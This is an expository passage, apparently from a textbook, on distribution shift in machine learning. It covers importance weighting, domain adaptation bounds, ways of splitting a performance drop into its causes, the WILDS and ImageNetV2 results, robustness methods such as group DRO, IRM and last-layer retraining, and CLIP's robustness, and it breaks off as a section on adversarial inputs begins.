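Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. Suppose a city uses a model to judge from street photographs whether a car is parked illegally. Of the training photographs, 80% were taken during the day and 20% at night, but in use half are taken at night. The model is wrong on 5% of day photographs and 20% of night ones. Its expected error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% on the training mix and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5% in use.

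Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training case by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how common such an input is in use to how common it is in training. If p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, averaging over p with these weights gives the same result as averaging over q, because p(x) · w(x) = q(x). Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night. A test set of 1,000 photographs in the old proportions would contain about 40 errors by day and 40 by night. The weighted total is 40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 125, or 12.5%, which is the correct error rate for the new mix and requires no labeled photographs from it.

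Developers can apply the same weights during training. A model too simple to learn p(y|x) exactly has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and the weights prioritise the inputs it will receive in use. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira show that ordinary fitting is biased when the model is too simple, and that weighting removes this bias as the sample grows. With a limited sample, weighting also makes the results more variable.

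The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common rule of thumb for how much weighting reduces precision. It is 640 for the 1,000 parking photographs, so weighting is like discarding about a third of the data. The rule assumes that losses vary equally by day and by night, but in this example they vary more at night, and the real figure is nearer 500. If only 1% of the training photographs showed night, each night photograph would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

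The method fails if there are no night photographs, because the night weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. Reweighting only the day photographs gives an estimated error of 5%, but the true error could be from 2.5% to 52.5%, depending on the error rate at night. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that lenders have this problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

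For inputs as complex as photographs or census records, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, but developers can estimate their ratio by training a second model to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If both sets are the same size and the second model gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the input's estimated weight is c/(1 − c).

Cai and colleagues showed the limits of weighting with models that predict employment from census data. A model trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under was 69% accurate on the general population, and reweighting the same sample raised this to 80%. When the sample contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%, and they needed new data from older people to raise it to 73%.

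### What counts as an input

Whether a problem counts as covariate shift depends partly on which variables someone chose to record. The learning theorist Shai Ben-David made this point in the discussions around the 2006 workshop. Given any two distributions, however different, one can add a feature to every input that names the distribution it came from. The probability of an outcome given this expanded input is then the same under both distributions, because the input identifies which source's rule applies. The assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged now holds, even though adding the feature reveals nothing new about the world.

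The new feature always has one value in the training data and the other in deployment, so no deployment input matches any training input. This turns the concept shift into a covariate shift that importance weighting can't handle. The covariate shift assumption is useful only if the training and deployment inputs also overlap.

In *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the 2009 collection, the philosopher Corfield discusses how leaving out a variable can make a shift disappear. If the top left pixel of a handwritten digit is dark in 80% of training images and 20% of test images, there is a covariate shift, but dropping the pixel removes it harmlessly. In the extreme case, a developer could map every input to a single point, which would make the training and deployment inputs match perfectly but the model useless.

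Corfield connects this to a puzzle by another philosopher, Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observed it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, so the data support two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed later. People expect green because of what they know about minerals and light. Similarly, a dataset alone cannot establish which of its patterns will carry over to new conditions, so developers have to get that knowledge from elsewhere.

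### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David and his co-authors developed the best-known guarantee for models that move between distributions, usually called the domain adaptation bound. Fix a class of models, such as all those that one network design can express. For a model h in the class, let e_train(h) and e_use(h) be its error rates under the training and deployment distributions. Let d, the divergence, be the largest difference between how often any two models in the class disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. Finally, let λ be the lowest total that any one model in the class can reach when its two error rates are added together. Then

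e_use(h) ≤ e_train(h) + d + λ

The proof is short. Let h* be the model that reaches λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_use(h) is at most e_use(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement in training.
3. In training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most e_train(h) + e_train(h*).

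Adding these up gives the bound, because e_use(h*) + e_train(h*) = λ. A model with 5% training error, a divergence of 10% and a best joint error of 2% will be wrong at most 17% of the time in use.

Developers can measure the first term and estimate the second from unlabeled inputs. The third requires labels from deployment, and a developer with plenty of those could test the model on them. Some methods therefore try to reduce only d, by training a network to represent its inputs so that training and deployment inputs look alike. Cai and colleagues tested one such method, DANN, on the satellite images. It reduced the loss caused by differences between the inputs but increased the loss caused by a changed relation between the network's features and land use, and it did no better overall than ordinary training. In terms of the bound, DANN seems to have lowered d and raised λ.

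In 2010, Ben-David and three co-authors proved that if either term is uncontrolled, no learner with labeled training data and unlabeled deployment inputs is guaranteed to succeed, even when p(y|x) is unchanged.

When d is large, a learner can fail even if λ is zero. For example, two cities might have the same parking rules by day and opposite rules at night, with all the labeled photographs taken in daytime. In each city, some model is right on every photograph, day or night, so λ is zero. But a learner sees the same data in both cities, so its answers at night will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

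A large λ can be just as harmful when the training and deployment inputs look alike. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, the deployment inputs are the odd ones, and each model in the class answers yes above some threshold. Any two thresholds disagree on nearly the same share of even and odd numbers, so d is close to zero. The right answer for even numbers is yes above 500 and no otherwise. The rule for odd numbers might be the same or the exact opposite, and it is impossible to tell which from the training data. If it is the opposite, the model that answers yes above 500 makes no errors in training but gets every odd number wrong.

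These results rule out guarantees against every possible shift, but a developer who knows something about the coming shift can do better. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the extra loss in use based on the distance between the training distribution and the one met in use. For ordinary training, the bound grows in proportion to this distance, and they give an example in which no better rate is possible. They also compare two robust methods. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance, and in their analysis it is preferable when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing limits how fast the loss can grow with distance, and can be the better choice when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated.

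### Splitting a drop into its causes

Because different shifts need different remedies, several groups have developed ways to estimate how much each shift contributes to a drop in performance. Suppose the city in the parking example also changes some of its night rules, and the model's error at night rises from 20% to 30%. Its overall error in use is then 17.5%, 9.5 points above its 8% error on the training mix.

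Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in error into two terms. The first is the change when the inputs shift but their relation to outcomes stays the same, and the second is the further change when that relation shifts too. In the parking example, the new mix of day and night raises the error from 8% to 12.5%, and the new rules raise it to 17.5%. Concept shift accounts for 5 of the 9.5 percentage points, or 53%.

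Cai and colleagues, who also presented their method at the 2022 workshop on principles of distribution shift, split the change in error into three terms. They compare the old and new relations between inputs and labels only on a shared distribution, proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which favours inputs that are common in both settings. In the example, this distribution is 68% day and 32% night. The error rises from 8% to 9.8% when the inputs move to the shared distribution, to 12.9% when the relation changes, and to 17.5% when the inputs move on to the deployment distribution. Concept shift, the second step, now accounts for 3.2 points, or 33% of the increase.

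So one method attributes most of the drop to concept shift and the other attributes most of it to covariate shift, though neither is wrong. The two-term formula requires an estimate of how the model would have done on every deployment input under the old relation, which is impossible to get for inputs that never occurred in training. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing relations only where the inputs overlap, but their last term then includes some of the damage from the new rules. A third method, from *Why Did the Model Fail?*, treats the possible causes as players in a cooperative game and divides the drop among them. Percentages from any of these methods are best treated as a guide to what to investigate.

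Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the loss to concept shift. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people of the same age and sex had a different chance of having a job in each state. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent concept shift was largely a difference in education levels between the two states.

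Singh and colleagues look for the groups that a shift hurts most, since an average can hide them. They took a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital and moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group making up 42% of the new patients. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the covariate shift and the concept shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group. Retraining might have hidden this problem.

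### Which kinds occur in practice

The most extensive evidence comes from WhyShift, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from five datasets of American census records, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another, then used Cai and colleagues' method to explain the losses. Among 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of cases. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the share of mainly concept-shift pairs as 80%.)

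This finding covers only large drops, and many shifts cause small ones. It also comes from tables with few columns, such as the nine features in the income data. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is so common in these tables because features are missing. They expect less of it in vision and language, since a photograph or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise describes covariate shift as dominant in those two fields, which explains why researchers have studied it so much more than concept shift.

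The kind of shift affects how much a developer can learn from an ordinary test score. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after each shift for 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. When they created an almost pure covariate shift by changing the mix of ages in California, accuracy before the shift explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after it. It explained 19% for income models moved from California to Puerto Rico, where 89% of the drop in accuracy came from concept shift. A developer who picked the best model in California would have had little reason to expect it to be the best in Puerto Rico.

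Algorithms designed for robustness did not solve the problem. Their rankings changed from one shift to the next, and methods that rebalance groups did about as well as the ordinary model they were built on. Better data helped more. The income model lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between people's records and their income differed strongly there for college-educated people in fields such as management and education. They guessed that language mattered in those jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census and retrained the model, which reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the remedy depended on knowledge specific to Puerto Rico.

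*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this explanation by attributing shift to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both what households earn and whether they receive food stamps. If a hidden variable u affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the outcome, a change in u causes covariate shift. If u affects only the outcome, and the outcome shapes the inputs, a change in u causes label shift. If u affects both, then p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues had set aside as rare. Only p(x, y|u) stays fixed, and a model can't use it without observing u.

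To check whether this happens in real data, Reddy and colleagues took eight datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) and measured how much information each part of the distribution gives about a record's source. Every dataset showed all four kinds of change. Concept shift was by far the largest, with a value near 2 in seven of the eight datasets.

Those concept-shift values cannot be right, because information about a yes-or-no outcome can never exceed one bit. Covariate shift plus concept shift must also equal label shift plus the change in p(x|y), but for hospital readmission the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18. If the other three figures are correct, concept shift should be about 0.08, slightly less than covariate shift. That is still above zero, which supports the claim that the kinds occur together, but it contradicts the claim that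 concept shift is far larger than the others.

Finding every kind of shift at once doesn't prove that a hidden confounder is responsible. Singh and colleagues saw covariate and concept shift together in their hospital data, and a difference in record-keeping explained much of the shift. The claim could also become true by definition. If a state's own rules count as a hidden variable, almost any cause of a shift will qualify, and the argument starts to resemble Ben-David's extra feature.

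Reddy and colleagues recommend recording more variables that carry information about the hidden ones, even if those variables don't cause the outcome. Nearly all the benefit came from adding plausible causes of the outcome. With a standard tree-based method, average accuracy after a shift was 69.9% using only clear causes, 76.7% after adding plausible causes, and 77.0% with every available variable. For a neural network, going from plausible causes to every available variable lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%.

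## Robustness to naturally occurring shifts

Researchers can often estimate which part of the distribution changed in census or taxi records, but they usually can't in photographs, tissue slides and online comments, so they measure how the shift affects a model instead. They train the model on data from some sources, test it on data from others, and report how far its accuracy falls. These shifts are natural in the sense that nobody picked or altered individual inputs to cause errors.

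### Measuring the drop

Each source of data, such as a hospital or a camera, is a domain. As Koh, Sagawa and colleagues explain in *WILDS* (2020), the right score depends on whether the model will be used on new domains. If it will, as when a model moves to another hospital, testers usually report average accuracy on the new domains. For subpopulation shifts, where the proportions of known groups change, testers report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Accuracy on any future mixture of those groups cannot be lower than this.

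Measuring a drop in performance also requires a baseline. Most researchers use held-out data from the training domains, which can mislead. Suppose a model learns to find ears of wheat in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. If the wheat there grows more densely, even a model trained on North American fields would do worse on them, so the shift causes only part of the drop. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. Their wheat model scored 63.3% on a set of new countries when its training data included some images from those countries and 49.6% when it didn't, so the shift lowered the score by 13.7 points. This comparison requires plenty of labeled data from the new places, so for several other datasets they had to use the usual baseline.

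### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for a decade it was the main benchmark for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the classifiers would score as well on a new test set built by the same method. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each category, using instructions based on the original ones. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

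Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The model with the highest original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the random error with 10,000 images is about one point.

The results gave little sign of another possible cause, overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years while tuning their models. If the models had overfit, the newest ones should have gained little on the new images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of images probably came from slightly different distributions, despite their efforts to match them.

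They also showed how little it takes to make such a difference. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category. From one pool of candidates they then built three test sets, all correctly labeled:

| Average share of workers who picked each image | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
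| 73% | −11.8 points |

The headline result comes from the set in the last row. Workers picked the original ImageNet images only 71% of the time, so by this measure the new images should have been slightly easier. Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the discrepancy in 2020. The share of workers who picked each image was a noisy estimate from a small number of workers, and the Flickr candidates were on the whole poorer examples of their categories than ImageNet's images. A candidate with a measured share of 70% therefore often had a lower true share. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The classifiers were less fragile than they had seemed, but a careful copy of a dataset had still contained a shift that its makers did not notice.

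### New hospitals and neglected groups

Unlike ImageNetV2, which was meant to avoid a shift, the ten datasets in WILDS contain shifts that developers meet in practice. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of about 456,000 small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes at five hospitals, and the model must decide whether each patch contains a tumour. An ordinary model was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% accurate on patches from another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumours, so guessing would have scored 50%. Differences in how laboratories stain their slides are probably the main cause of the drop. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

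CivilComments has 448,000 online comments that people rated as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues grouped the comments by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or white, and by whether they are toxic. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but in the worst group it was 56.0%. A model can learn to associate the mere mention of an identity with toxicity, and may then flag non-toxic comments, such as a Christian's polite remark that he won't shop somewhere.

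These figures don't measure how often natural shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop. They tested others, such as street scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users, but left them out because accuracy barely fell.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

The ordinary way to train on several domains is to pool the data and minimize the average loss. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives that use the domain labels, for instance by forcing the network to represent all domains alike. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these with ordinary training on seven image datasets, using the paper's own test suite, DomainBed. Every method had the same network architectures, the same random distortions of the training images and the same 20 attempts at finding good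 settings. Repeating everything three times meant training 45,900 networks.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, while the specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results of specialised methods on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a bigger network, stronger distortions and careful tuning, and they acknowledged that the specialised methods might also improve with the same changes. Much of the earlier progress had probably come from comparisons with weak baselines.

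Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS. On Camelyon17, the three specialised methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% from ordinary training. On CivilComments, however, one of them raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. This difference has to do with why models fail on each dataset.

### Waterbirds and the shortcut

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in general. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study such shortcuts under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear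 over water and 95% of landbirds over land.

| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that classifies each bird by the background alone is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. If half of each kind of bird appeared against a water background, the rule's accuracy would be 50%.

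Real networks don't follow the rule as strictly, but they rely on it. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average, with the test groups weighted by their proportions in the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this reliance, because using the background helps reduce the average loss.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can learn what a waterbird looks like and still make many mistakes because it gives too much weight to the background. They trained networks on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird was over water. These networks got only 38.4% right in the worst group of the normal test. When the same networks were tested on the birds against a plain grey background, the figure was 94%.

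### Three remedies and their assumptions

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes what training tries to minimize. Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of E[loss(f(X), Y) | g]

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group, with a larger increase for a higher loss. It then updates the model in proportion to that weight, so groups that the model handles badly gain influence over training.

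Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO by itself can fail to improve accuracy on the worst group. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognize blond hair. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image, so no group had a high training loss for group DRO to reduce. When a strong penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting so closely, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

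Group DRO assumes that future data will be a mixture of groups that people have labeled in advance. The labels needn't be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, the result was still 78.9%. But Camelyon17 tests on a new hospital, which is not a mixture of old ones, and group DRO did slightly worse there than ordinary training. It helped on CivilComments because the groups were known.

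Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for new environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that has learned to recognize cows by green pasture and fails when a cow stands on a beach. If 80% of cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies in strength, while the link between the animal's shape and the label does not. A method that compares the two countries could detect this difference, which is lost if the photographs are pooled.

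Their mathematical example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and an effect X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both measurements is

(X₁ + σ²X₂) / (σ² + 1)

In an environment where σ² is 10, X₂ gets a weight of 0.91, and where σ² is 20 it gets 0.95. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same final rule is optimal in every training environment, so here it should keep X₁ and drop X₂. This loses some accuracy in the training environments but protects against environments where X₂ relates differently to the target, such as one where a faulty sensor always reads a million.

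That search is too hard to do exactly. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures, in each environment, how steeply the loss changes with w at w = 1. If no rescaling would reduce the loss, the slope is zero. The algorithm adds the squared slopes to the ordinary loss as a penalty.

The usual test of IRM, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), uses coloured handwritten digits. The model must tell whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model that relies on colour scores 85% in training and 10% in the test, while one that relies on shape scores 75% in both.

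In the DomainBed version of Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy across the three environments, against 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the experimenters chose settings using labelled data from the test environment. When they used held-out training data instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Choosing settings this way favours models that rely on colour, because colour predicts the label 85% of the time in the training data and digit shape only 75%. A developer who can't sample the new environment has no obvious way to tell good settings from bad ones.

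*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) also found invariant risk minimization no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, although removing the colour solved the task. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the practical version of the method failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape was not.

IRM also assumes that the recorded inputs have a stable relation to the outcome, but a hidden confounder can make that relation unstable. Reddy and colleagues constructed data in which Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with a higher average X have a lower average Y. Ordinary training, IRM and group DRO all learned that Y falls as X rises. The model learned the correct direction when it also received summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean. Searching for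 invariance tends to discard this information about the environment.

Last-layer retraining follows from the finding about grey backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its final layer, which turns features into an answer, with a new one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. In that dataset the background no longer predicts the bird, so the new layer gives it little weight. Fitting one layer takes minutes. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, then average accuracy. In MultiNLI, one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is to rely on words like "never".

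| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Both methods greatly improve performance on the worst group but lower average performance by about one to five points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common that group will be in use and how much errors on it matter.

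Retraining only the final layer assumes that the earlier layers have kept the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues found a case where this assumption failed. They stacked a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a car or a truck, and trained a network to identify the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the network learned so little about vehicles that a new final layer couldn't recover the answer. Exceptions in 1% of the images were enough to prevent this failure. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

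Someone also has to supply the balanced dataset, which requires knowing what the shortcut is. This is feasible for backgrounds and negation words, but the hospital with the metal tokens would first have had to notice the tokens.

### Equal scores, different models

The colour of the digits predicted the training labels better than their shape did, so any method that maximized training accuracy was bound to use colour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another way models can fail in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a large study from Google. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

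Waterbirds can illustrate this too. A model that relies entirely on the background and a model that uses only the bird but misidentifies 5% of every group would both score 95% on data like the training set. If each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 95%. Because the original test can't separate the two models, which one a developer ends up with may be a matter of luck.

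D'Amour and colleagues looked for this kind of luck in realistic systems. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, and confirmed that their test scores were nearly the same. They then ran three types of stress test, which compared accuracy across subgroups, measured performance on shifted data, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed when it shouldn't. The models performed differently on the stress tests in every application studied, which included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

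The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Surgeons sometimes mark suspicious moles with ink, and one skin cancer model relied on the marks. The marks may reflect things the surgeon knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on that data has to use them. Retraining with another seed won't help, and the developer needs different data. When the problem is underspecification, one of the candidate models may already behave well. The developer can find it with a stress test, without giving up ordinary accuracy, if they know which behaviour to test for.

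### Accuracy on the line

Across models of widely differing quality, test scores often predict accuracy in new conditions well, even though models with the same score can behave very differently. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on the original distribution against accuracy after a shift for a wide range of models. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, regardless of network design, amount of training data or length of training. This was true of variants of ImageNet and of the WILDS datasets for satellite images and wildlife cameras.

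Recht and colleagues, who had seen the same pattern on ImageNetV2, offered a simple model of how it could arise. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in the right way, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Undo Φ, and accuracy on each test set becomes a linear function of s, so accuracy on one set is also a linear function of accuracy on the other. They meant this only as an illustration. It does show what the line requires, which is that one kind of skill matters on both sets.

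The line gives a fairer way to compare models. For ImageNetV2 it is roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 73%, it lies 4.4 points above the line, and this difference is its effective robustness. A second model that scores 85% on the old test and 74.2% on the new one is more accurate under the shift, but its effective robustness is zero because its accuracy drops as much as expected. Researchers who compare only the new scores would mistake its higher accuracy for robustness.

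The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy has been observed for particular shifts and does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on Camelyon17 and on some artificial image corruptions. The relationship also failed for the income models moved from California to Puerto Rico. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative.

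The coloured digits show how that can happen. If a model classifies a share a of the images by colour and the rest by shape, its training accuracy is 75% + 10a points and its test accuracy is 75% − 65a points. Each point gained in training therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, and choosing the model with the highest accuracy under the training conditions means choosing the one that does worst under the new conditions.

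### The argument from scale

The line encouraged the optimistic view that developers need not design special methods for robustness, because enough varied data will provide it. Larger models trained on more data do better on ordinary tests, so, the argument goes, they should also do better under shifts. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on web data, did better still under shifts, well above the line.

The claim about larger models is right where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the ordinary test, though progress can be slow. The best model in Recht and colleagues' study scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet test. To reach that score on ImageNetV2, a model following the linear trend would need about 93% on the original test. If the trend doesn't hold, a better ordinary score may bring no improvement on shifted data.

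CLIP is clearly more accurate on shifted data than the trend for standard ImageNet models predicts. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labeled images. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1%, while the standard network scored 64.3%, almost exactly as the trend predicts. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%.

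CLIP differed from earlier models in the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions, and the training objective, any of which could explain its advantage. Alex Fang and colleagues varied these separately in 2022 and found that the kind of images accounted for nearly all of the gain in robustness, while adding more images of the same kind contributed little. This supports the part of the argument about variety and counts against the part about scale.

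Variety could help simply because the web images include near copies of the test images. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who had raised this possibility in a talk at the 2023 Distribution Shifts workshop, removed the training images most similar to the test sets and retrained CLIP. It lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall, so near copies are not the main explanation. In a later study, presented at ICLR in 2025, they removed whole styles. A CLIP model trained only on natural photographs was much worse at recognizing drawings and other renditions, so CLIP's original skill with drawings came largely from having seen many of them in training.

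On this evidence, web data improve robustness mostly by adding conditions to the training set that would otherwise be unfamiliar. For many products, that is enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar point about their own benchmarks, noting that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect some labeled cartoons. But the approach only works if the web has examples of what the system will encounter, and it has few examples of the slides a particular hospital will produce next year. More data from the old setting also can't help with a concept shift like the one between taxi rides in New York and Bogotá.

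Wildlife cameras are an intermediate case. Koh and colleagues' ordinary model scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones, on a 0-to-100 measure that weights rare and common species equally. Sachin Goyal and colleagues later fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same data and reached 59.9 and 46.0. The newer model was about as good at new locations as the old one had been at familiar ones. That is useful to an ecologist, but the gap between familiar and new cameras narrowed only from 16.0 points to 13.9.

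### What newer models have solved

Vision models have since improved so much that some of the old tests are nearly obsolete. ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected because a standard network got them wrong, and the ImageNet network in Radford and colleagues' comparison scored 2.7% on it. Meta's Perception Encoder, a CLIP-type model released in April 2025, scored 92.6%. It also scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2, where the old line predicts 74.6%. That 5.2-point drop between the two is about half what it was in 2019.

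In 2024, researchers at Scale AI ran an experiment similar to ImageNetV2 on language models, writing about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some families of models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

Shortcuts have been more persistent. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues tested leading vision-language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on edited pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models had no trouble with the unedited versions. They counted the legs or stripes in the edited ones correctly 17% of the time on average, and usually gave the number that is normally correct. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, much as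 it had for the waterbirds. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. A model trained on many pictures of five-legged animals would presumably learn to count their legs, but its developers would still have to anticipate other patterns that nearly always hold in the training data.

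## Worst-case inputs, corrupted data and strategic users

Natural shifts, such as a hospital changing the stain on the slides its tumour detector reads, are not attempts to fool a model. A bank, however, also deals with people who can gain by changing its data. A forger may alter the scan of a cheque so that the bank's software misreads the amount. A fraudster may slip false repayment records into the data for the bank's next model. A loan applicant who has worked out how the bank scores people may open a second credit card to gain a few points.

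The forger changes the model's input after training to make it err. The fraudster changes the training distribution, so the model can fail even on ordinary inputs. The applicant wants a loan and may deserve one. Their behaviour, unlike a natural shift, depends on the model or on how the bank will use it. A new stain changes the slides in the same way whichever detector the hospital runs, but a forger looks for a new weak point when the software changes.

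### Altered inputs

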